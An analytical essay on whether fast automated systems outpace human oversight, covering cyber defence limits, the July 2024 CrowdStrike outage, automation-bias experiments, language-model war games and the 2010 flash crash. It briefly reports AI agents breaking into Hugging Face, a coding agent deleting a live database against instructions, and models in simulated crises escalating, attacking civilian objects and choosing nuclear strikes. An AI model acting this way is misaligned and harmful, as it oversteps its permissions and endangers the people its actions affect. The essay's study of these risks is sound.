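An intruder who gets into a network usually tries to move from the first machine to others. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time this takes "breakout time". Its 2026 *Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before, and a fastest case of 27 seconds. These figures come from CrowdStrike's own investigations, though the company sells rapid response and benefits when buyers worry about speed.

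People usually take much longer. In a 2021 survey for CrowdStrike, security staff and managers estimated that their organisations needed 11 hours after detecting an incident to understand it and another 16 to contain and repair it. These figures are old and were estimated rather than measured, and a good team does far better. But even a team that met CrowdStrike's target of detecting an intrusion in one minute, investigating it in ten and containing it within 60 would be too slow for the average breakout.

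Understanding an intrusion can take even longer than containing it. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Isolating the first compromised machine is better suited to automation than patching, because the decision window may be only 27 seconds and the defender can act before anyone understands the attack.

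### Limits on a hospital network

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes that people decide in advance which actions the software may take. He calls these pre-authorised limits an "action envelope". People can halt the software and later check a sample of its actions. The software may not act outside the envelope without approval, even when the action cannot wait.

Ghanem asks how much harm a mistaken action would do, whether people could undo it, and whether the decision must be made in less time than a competent review would take. He also asks whether something independent can check the result, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information behind the decision. He considers reversibility the most important criterion.

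| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one office laptop | Act at once, then tell a technician | Staff can reconnect it, and one person loses some working time |
| Isolate the server that holds drug orders | Ask the security and clinical officers on duty | Staff can reconnect it, but cannot undo harm to a patient in the meantime |
| Attack the network the intrusion came from | Never | The defender may hit an innocent owner's machines and cannot repair them |

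The rule for air defence crews, which is based on the harm from each kind of mistake, also explains the difference between the laptop and the server. Suppose mistakenly isolating the laptop loses one hour of work and missing an intrusion loses 1,000. The software should then isolate the laptop whenever the probability of an intrusion exceeds 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If mistakenly isolating the server does as much harm as losing 500 hours of work, the threshold rises to 33 per cent, and most alerts are not that reliable.

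Ghanem would allow software to isolate a production machine automatically if staff had tested its restoration. The drug server needs that test, but the test isn't enough, because patients could miss doses while the server is isolated. Ghanem acknowledges that systems with physical effects need separate treatment. These include power grids, where computer networks control breakers, as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid showed. While the hospital's officers decide whether to isolate the server, the software could block the infected laptop's connection to it and leave all other connections in place.

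The limits also need to cap how many machines the system can isolate on its own. An intruder who learns what triggers an isolation could imitate it on hundreds of machines and make the defence shut down the hospital. Stopping automatic isolation after, say, 20 laptops in ten minutes would prevent that, but if a real attack spread faster, further isolations would have to wait for a person. The hospital has to weigh both risks when it sets the cap.

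Striking back should not be automated, because speed gives it little advantage. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, but a hospital can protect itself by blocking the traffic without identifying them. Other irreversible actions, such as wiping a disk that may hold the only copy of a record, should not be automated either. In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. A stored snapshot made recovery possible.

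### Who checks an automatic repair?

Software can now repair flaws as well as contain intruders. The 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, barred human help. The entrants found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced acceptable patches for 68 per cent of those they found. Ghanem reports an average cost of about $152 per task.

Automated review of a software repair may fail if the same kind of model writes the repair and reviews it. Suppose 10 per cent of repairs contain a new flaw and the reviewer normally misses 20 per cent of flaws. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the writer's, 2 per cent of repairs contain a flaw that gets through. If the reviewer misses 60 per cent of flaws introduced by its own kind of model, the figure rises to 6 per cent. Ghanem uses the ratio between the two figures, here 3, to measure shared blind spots. His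 paper reports no original experiment, and he treats the full claim as a hypothesis. Conventional tests, a different model or a person can provide a more independent check, but tests cover only the faults their designers thought of.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers an update to its Falcon security software. The update was meant to detect a newly observed attack technique, but it crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, including computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

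CrowdStrike's root cause analysis traced the crash to new detection rules that used 21 inputs, when the Falcon program on each machine supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing input, it read memory outside the permitted area, and because it ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. An automatic checker had approved the rules because it also had a fault. The company trusted the checker because earlier updates of the same type had worked.

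CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. That was quick for people diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, but machines around the world had been downloading the file from the first minute, and withdrawing it protected only those that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed whenever they started, so they could not download a correction, and technicians had to delete the file by hand from each one.

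People had authorised CrowdStrike's detection updates in advance, but had not limited how many machines could receive one at once. Customers could already delay new versions of the main program, but CrowdStrike sent detection updates to everyone together.

A staged release would have sent the file to a small group first. If CrowdStrike had started with 0.1 per cent of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed. If it had missed the problem and continued to 1 per cent, the total would have been 85,000. The company would also have needed the release to halt automatically when machines stopped reporting, since a crashed computer cannot report the crash. With stages of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 per cent and a 30-minute wait between them, the last machines would have received the update 90 minutes late. During that time they would have lacked one new detection rule but kept all their existing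 protection. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these updates and given customers more control over them.

The failure is a reason not to let a fast action reach millions of machines before anyone knows whether it works, but it is not a reason to avoid isolating a single laptop just as quickly, since a mistake there affects one person.

### Does defence have to match the attacker's speed?

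Companies can prevent some attacks without reacting to them. Of the 43 newly exploited flaws in Rapid7's report, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user, so an attacker needed only to reach the vulnerable system. Taking that system off the public internet closes this route however quickly an exploit appears. If the system has to stay online, a filter can block the attack while staff test the fix. In Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day* (2026), Ryan Dewhurst, whose company tracks exploited flaws, recommends such filters only to gain time. He was discussing a US directive of June 2026 that gives federal agencies three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws, a deadline he called ambitious.

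Dividing a network into separate zones also gives defenders more time to respond. Suppose a team needs 45 minutes to stop an intruder who can reach the patient records in 29 minutes. The team would be 16 minutes too late. If the records were in a separate zone that took another 29 minutes to enter, the team would have 13 minutes to spare. Against an intruder who needs 27 seconds for each step, the separate zone would add only 27 seconds, and automatic isolation would still be necessary.

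The barriers between networks can also fail. VulnCheck found that network edge devices, which include firewalls, were the most frequent targets in 2025, with 191 of 884 newly exploited flaws. But an attack that begins before a flaw is disclosed does not reach every machine at once. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) studied coordinated disclosure, in which researchers give a vendor time to prepare a fix before publishing a flaw. An older measure, which scored each flaw as a success or failure, rated the practice effective only 56 per cent of the time. When they counted attack traffic at individual machines instead, they found that coordinated disclosure prevented 95 per cent of it.

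That result predates the latest AI models, and researchers are now giving vendors less time to fix flaws before disclosing them. Google's Project Zero, which searches for software flaws, will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 by January 2028, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic has adopted a 30-day deadline for serious flaws, arguing that the old deadlines were set for fixes that moved "at human speed". The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that the pressure could make software maintainers "burn out and give up".

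The Cipher Brief is right that a person who must approve the isolation of every system can be too slow to contain an intruder. Its argument is weaker for the rest of network defence, because staff can decide before an attack which systems to expose, where to separate the network and how to restore it. They can also test a patch on a few machines while a filter protects the others.

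## Experiments on human checking and simulated crises

Experimenters can repeat a decision hundreds of times and change one condition, such as the time available or the display, which is impossible with a real event like the shooting down of Iran Air 655. In principle, this lets them separate the effect of time from the effects of training or bad advice. They have studied how well people catch a machine's errors and whether machines that act quickly make a crisis between states more violent. The evidence on checking is better than the evidence on crises, but few of the studies isolate speed. Participants had seconds to decide in some experiments and no time limit in others. No lives depended on their decisions, and they never faced an action that they could not undo.

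### A friend-or-foe test in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied who follows a machine's advice by testing 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer.

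The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right half the time, it would have contradicted participants half the time. People therefore sided with the adviser in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements, assuming that hardly anyone changed an answer the adviser had confirmed.

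People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong.

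Since half the advice was right, changing an answer was sometimes correct, so a better measure of checking is the share of changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Among people who had done badly during practice, that share rose from about 50 per cent for those who knew little about AI to nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people tell good advice from bad. But the researchers could not assign that knowledge at random, and people who have it may differ in other ways. Their statistical models also explained very little of the variation in who changed an answer.

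### Random advice about simulated strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people random advice from a robot. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight greyscale images, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. After the robot agreed or disagreed, the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

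The robot warned that it could make mistakes, but the participants did not know that its advice was random and never learned whether they had been right. The instructions reminded them that errors could kill children. The researchers ran the experiment in a laboratory and then online.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
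| Kept the answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the online participants' final answers were right less than half the time. This would be expected if people who are usually right defer to a guess. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time and always gives way will be right in only 35 per cent of disagreements. The robot agreed with participants half the time, so accuracy over all trials fell by about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

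The robot's form made little difference. In the laboratory, it did not matter whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen. Online, people reversed their answers 67.9 per cent of the time with a robot that had a face and gestures, and 65.1 per cent with a camera-equipped machine that showed its verdict in a text box. People who thought the robot was intelligent deferred to it more.

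Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. If a person and an adviser make independent mistakes, the person should defer whenever the adviser is right more often. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They were wrong to assume that the robot was competent, but the experiment gave them no way to test that. The study is therefore good evidence that people trust an unproven machine too readily, but weaker evidence that they fail to check a machine when they can.

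### The missing test of time pressure

Neither experiment shows how much a shorter decision window harms checking. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But in those rounds they had less time and also saw less of the aircraft, and the harder rounds always followed the easier ones. The researchers did not set out to test time pressure, because they considered its effect well established by earlier work.

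Holbrook and colleagues let people deliberate for as long as they liked, so the participants who abandoned correct answers were not rushed. More time would not have helped them, because the image without its symbol gave no clue to the right answer. An officer rereading an outdated target file would have the same problem. To isolate the effect of time, an experiment would have to give people the same advice and the same means of checking it, and randomly vary the time allowed between 5, 20 and 60 seconds. The driving studies varied the time available, but they tested drivers taking back the wheel rather than people reviewing a recommendation.

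### From the laboratory to the command post

Some features of a command post would probably make automation bias worse than it was in these experiments. Participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, whereas a reviewer of AI-selected targets usually starts with the machine's answer and has no earlier judgement to compare it with.

The experimental advice was also wrong half the time, whereas a system that armed forces have adopted may almost always be right. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. That finding fits the experience of the Patriot crews in 2003.

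Neither experiment could measure omission errors like those FirstEnergy's operators made in 2003, because participants received advice in almost every round and so had no chance to make them.

Other differences could make officers more careful than the participants. Officers have training, colleagues, several sources of information and responsibility for the result, whereas most of the participants were members of the public or students, working alone with one adviser. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. Participants did take it seriously, however, and were more reluctant to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy".

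The 7 or 10 seconds in the aircraft test are realistic for a ship facing a fast missile. They are shorter than the 20 seconds per target that an Israeli officer reported in Gaza, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

### Getting people to check

Holbrook and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing functions, rules or design features that make people think before they accept advice. The software might withhold its recommendation until the user has spent some time on the problem, or give it only on request. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such measures reduced overtrust when people used AI to plan healthy meals. These studies do not show that the same measures work for decisions about targets.

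In both military-style experiments, participants had to commit to an answer before hearing the advice, which is a mild forcing function, yet Holbrook's participants gave way in most disagreements. Committing first probably helps only if the person can also go back to the evidence. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly found that the most effective designs encourage users to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

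Checking takes time, so how it can be done depends on how long people have to decide. An officer with an hour can compare a target with a recent photograph before seeing the software's ranking, but a crew with 14 seconds has to do its checking before those seconds begin.

Switching an AI off for a while may not restore its users' independent judgement. In the three experiments of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images with help from an AI that consistently got one type wrong. In the last experiment, people who had worked with the AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, with no decline over successive trials, and carried the bias over to ambiguous images. The researchers suspect that people had learned a wrong rule from the AI. If that also happens in a command post, a team trained on one system would be a poor independent check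 on it.

### Cadets who resisted bad advice

The strongest evidence that people can resist a machine's mistakes comes from West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets the same aircraft test that Horowitz and Kahn had used. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

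Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they knew the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent of the time when they knew it had not. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases.

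The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice aircraft right compared with 52 per cent. They would therefore have had more chances to abandon a correct answer for wrong advice, which makes their low error rate more impressive.

But the study cannot show that military training caused the difference. Cadets are a selected group, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the civilians took the test in 2022, before many people had used AI chatbots. The cadets were also not experienced officers in a real operation.

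Kahn and colleagues also conclude that people in both groups rejected good advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed bad advice. This finding looks unreliable. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI adviser, so there should have been about 1,560 easier rounds with an AI adviser. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the adviser and the participant agreed from the start. A participant who was already right and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

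As a real example of such rejection, they cite USS Vincennes, whose crew they say overruled a correct identification by Aegis. But if the change of track number misled the captain, he erred because he didn't get the right information from the machine, not because he distrusted it.

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military ethical decisions, gives some further evidence that people resist machine advice. Participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Several doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. However, people are not always aware of what has influenced them, and they are likely to be more sceptical of a machine's advice on a moral dilemma than of its judgement about an aircraft's shape.

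### RAND's war game at machine speed

A reviewer who misses an error may cause one wrongful strike. Between armed states, the larger fear is escalation, in which violence may grow beyond what either side wanted. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, one common concern about military AI is that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause inadvertent escalation.

RAND, an American research organisation, used a war game to study how autonomous systems affect escalation for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in its region, and all four countries had autonomous systems. Players varied how much autonomy they gave their systems, partly to signal resolve. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation.

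Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways humans "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The fighting went on until people died, though the team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring much. The first human deaths made the players much more tense. The report also warns that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signs that the other side wants to de-escalate.

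This was a single exploratory game with no slower version for comparison, so the escalation may have come from the scenario, the players or the designers' assumptions about how autonomous systems behave, rather than from the machines' speed. RAND's result shows how speed could cause escalation, but it can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

A real test of whether shorter deadlines increase escalation would require running the same scenario many times, with minutes to decide in some games and hours in others. Suppose 30 per cent of the slow games and 50 per cent of the fast ones ended in serious escalation. Researchers would need about 90 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few organisations could bring together enough experienced officials for that many games.

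### Language models in command

Researchers can run as many crisis games with a language model as they can pay for. They describe a country and a crisis to the model, list the available actions, let it choose, and then describe the consequences. Each turn may represent a day of the crisis, however quickly the model answers. These games test what a model chooses, and most do not measure the effect of a shorter decision window.

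Rivera and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2024. They varied the model and the opening situation and scored how violent the chosen actions were. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London summarises the study as finding that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models' developers have replaced them several times. The study also had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been more restrained.

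The March 2024 version of *Human vs. Machine: Behavioral Differences Between Expert Humans and Language Models* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues) compared the choices of 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis with those of language models. The researchers varied the accuracy of an AI weapon, the training of its crew and China's response. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. These models are out of date. The study did not give some experts less time than others, so it compares judgement but does not test the effect of speed.

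In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations in three regions to see what GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 would attack. All three models chose attacks on civilian objects, which the laws of war prohibit. Llama averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for the civilian casualties risked by the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

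The rise may reflect a worsening war, a change in the models' behaviour as the game went on, or both. Speed did not cause it, since early and late turns moved at the same pace. Drinkall used publicly available models, which now have successors, and he does not claim that his results predict how versions adapted for the military would behave.

Researchers have since widened the range of decisions they test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) covers proliferation, non-proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

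### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne's study is the most elaborate of these and comes closest to testing time pressure. In 21 games totaling 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

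Sometimes the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to imitate an accident or a communications failure. Only the side that had made the choice knew the change was unintended. Payne also used seven crisis scenarios and varied whether there was a deadline. He recorded each model's reasoning, forecasts and actions, and who won.

No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, a model reduced the level of violence. Threats led to a stronger response more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but the models showed little of the reluctance to use any nuclear weapon that many scholars see in human leaders.

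Conflicts also escalated faster when both sides' threats were credible. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which Payne cites, suggest that people find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it. A government that automates its forces to deter an enemy might therefore make a crisis more dangerous if deterrence fails.

Deadlines changed which models won. The counts below are calculated from Payne's reported win rates and head-to-head scores, and exclude the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

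| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

One model, evidently GPT-5.2, was passive in open-ended crises but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose by a deadline. The same danger plausibly applies to human leaders, because a leader who expects to lose when time runs out has little reason to hold back.

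However, the samples are small. If deadlines made no difference, a gap as large as Claude's would still appear by chance about one time in 16. The changes for Claude and GPT-5.2 are not independent evidence, because the two models played each other in six of the games. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes from those without.

A deadline in the story limited the number of turns left in the crisis, not the time the model had to think. Payne therefore tested the pressure of an approaching defeat rather than a decision window too short for anyone to understand the situation. His rules may also have encouraged escalation, since every game produced a winner and 86 per cent ended in a knockout, whereas real governments can often settle for less than outright victory.

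War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* objects to commentators who took the study as proof that military AI will create new routes to escalation. The article argues that war games played by language models provide data about the models, not about the people whose behaviour drives real conflicts. Payne presents his results as a study of machine psychology. They would be more relevant to a real crisis if a government let such a model choose its actions, or if officials followed its advice as readily as Holbrook's participants followed the robot. No study has yet given human leaders a model's advice in a crisis and varied the time they have to consider it.

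### Evidence that speed is not the cause

Payne's own games are the best evidence against speed as the cause of machine escalation. The models worked at much the same speed with and without a deadline, yet GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under the two conditions. Drinkall's results show similar variation between models. Llama chose nearly four times as many attacks on civilian objects as Gemini in the same kind of simulation. In both studies, the differences came from the model and the situation it faced.

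Payne describes an earlier study in which he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros analysed nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so greatly lowered their scores. If a fast system can be either too aggressive or too trusting, slowing it down would not be enough to make it safe, and a fast system might escalate less than a slower one if its model were more cautious.

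## What happens when fast systems are connected

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour as trading programs belonging to separate firms reacted to one another. The crash is stronger evidence of how rival machines behave than a simulated crisis, because it happened in real markets and the exchanges recorded every trade. People had between a few seconds and a few minutes to respond. Most of the damage was reversible, because prices recovered and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades.

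### The crash of 6 May 2010

The main account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints its summary. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt on May 6. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55 per cent since the morning.

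At 2:32 a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The group set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the group had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

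| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund group's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | Futures fall about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses futures trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, trade at one cent |
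| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them, so they soon began to sell, often to each other. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the program sells 3,600, even though nobody new wants to own them. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

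Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the Chicago exchange, said the futures price dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in roughly half a second just before the pause, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. A person could hardly have worked out what was happening in five seconds, so the pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the cycle of selling. Buyers returned, and the fund's program, still following the same rule, sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51 while prices were rising.

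The pause applied only to futures. In the stock market, many firms' programs had already paused, as intended, so that staff could assess the situation. The staff had to decide whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Many firms reduced their offers or withdrew. Others traded by hand but could follow only some shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Each firm had good reason to be cautious, but together the firms left some shares with almost no buyers. CME Group, the owner of the Chicago exchange, reported that the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture, but orders went to other exchanges and the price kept falling.

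That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40 p.m. Trades closer to the 2:40 prices stood, including sales at half price.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined records of individual futures trades and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. The fund's order was not the only pressure on the market. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to market manipulation. An opponent who understands how automated systems react can trigger those reactions deliberately.

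### The automatic stops that followed

After the crash of October 1987, American regulators introduced an automatic halt to trading for steep falls across the whole market. It did not take effect in 2010 because prices fell about 9 per cent, short of the 10 per cent threshold. Under the rules of the time, even a 10 per cent fall after 2:30 p.m. would not have halted trading.

The current rules are stricter, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), which made them permanent. Before 3:25 p.m., trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. A fall like the one in 2010 would probably trigger the first halt.

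In June 2010, regulators and exchanges also introduced a five-minute pause in trading for any large company whose share price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. That rule took effect only after the price had moved, whereas its replacement, limit up-limit down, prevents trades outside a moving price band, as the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) explains. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the band is 5 per cent for most large companies and 10 per cent for other shares, and doubles around the opening and close. If a share has averaged $40 over the past five minutes, a 5 per cent band allows trades only between $38 and $42, which prevents sales at a cent. Trading can still pause for five minutes when the price has good reason to move further. The SEC approved the scheme as a pilot in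 May 2012 and made it permanent in April 2019, according to the Federal Register (2020).

The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Each time, exchange staff and regulators opened a shared call before the index reached the threshold and stayed on it until all shares were trading again. Software stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares, and people coordinated the restart. The exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence for this "not conclusive", but saw no sign that the halts had done harm.

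Automatic stops can also interfere with each other. On the morning of 24 August 2015, safeguards delayed the opening of nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded funds, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without current prices for those shares, investors could not easily tell what the funds were worth. The funds' prices then fell so fast that they set off 1,278 trading halts. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that E-mini futures had reached their 5 per cent limit before shares began trading, so the market was already under strain.

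### Tight coupling

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last quickly and with little slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in a system with both properties, even if its builders and operators are careful.

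In the crash of 2010, each part of the market worked as intended, but together they left sellers with too few buyers. The fund's program sold at the rate its owner had chosen, the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small as usual, and other firms' programs paused when prices moved too far. In Spain, too, relays that protected individual power stations helped bring down the grid, although some of the relays were set incorrectly.

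Perrow also saw a dilemma for the people who run these systems. Complexity requires staff on the spot who can investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires a fixed response that everyone carries out at once. A pause eases the dilemma by briefly loosening the coupling, so that staff can investigate after the fixed response. The five-second pause was long enough only for the fixed response, while the 15-minute halts of 2020 also gave people time to talk.

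The theory is hard to test because analysts often judge how tightly coupled a system was only after it has failed. It is more useful for design, since designers can look in advance for places where a delay, a limit or a backup would stop a failure from spreading.

### Joining sensors to weapons

Armed forces are deliberately connecting their systems more tightly. In the past, a battery or ship relied heavily on its own radar, and staff often passed information between services by voice or by retyping it. The Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) programme, a collection of projects and shared standards, is meant to let one service's sensors quickly send data to weapons belonging to another service or an ally. The Pentagon is also adopting the Maven Smart System across the US forces so that headquarters with separate pictures of the battlefield can share one.

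Connecting systems speeds up the machines' part of the decision loop but not the person's. The example below assumes that an officer needs five minutes to review a target whether or not the systems are connected.

| Step | Separate systems | Connected systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 20 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Human review | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Action | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Total | 30 minutes | 5 minutes 40 seconds |
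| Review as a share of the total | 17% | 88% |

The review takes as long as before, but it is now the only step that a commander can shorten by much. Cutting a minute from it would have shortened the old loop by 3 per cent, but shortens the new one by 18 per cent. Even if the machines took no time, the loop would still last five minutes. Annett and Giordano describe a related effect in which AI removes delays that once forced people to pause and reflect, so speed dominates and judgement is compressed.

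However, whether to cut the review depends on the decision window, not on the high percentage alone. If the target is a building, the extra five minutes make no difference. If it is a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, the old system would have missed it before the officer saw anything, while the new one leaves 9 minutes and 20 seconds for the review. In that case, connection makes a careful human decision possible. The pressure to cut the review comes from other sources, such as a long queue of targets or a belief that the enemy's loop is shorter.

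### Shared records and repeated reports

When many users share a record, an error in it reaches all of them. Suppose ten headquarters each keep their own file on a site, and each file has an independent 5 per cent chance of carrying the wrong label. There is a 40 per cent chance that at least one file is wrong, but almost no chance that all ten are, so if there is an error, anyone who compares the files will probably notice a disagreement. If all ten headquarters use one file with the same error rate, they will all be wrong 5 per cent of the time and all be right the rest. The average number of mistaken headquarters is the same, but a shared file leaves no disagreement that might expose the mistake.

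A shared record also has an advantage, since one correction reaches everybody. In the Minab case, a link to the official target database could have passed on the analyst's 2019 note about the site, which could have saved the people in the school if somebody had acted on the note.

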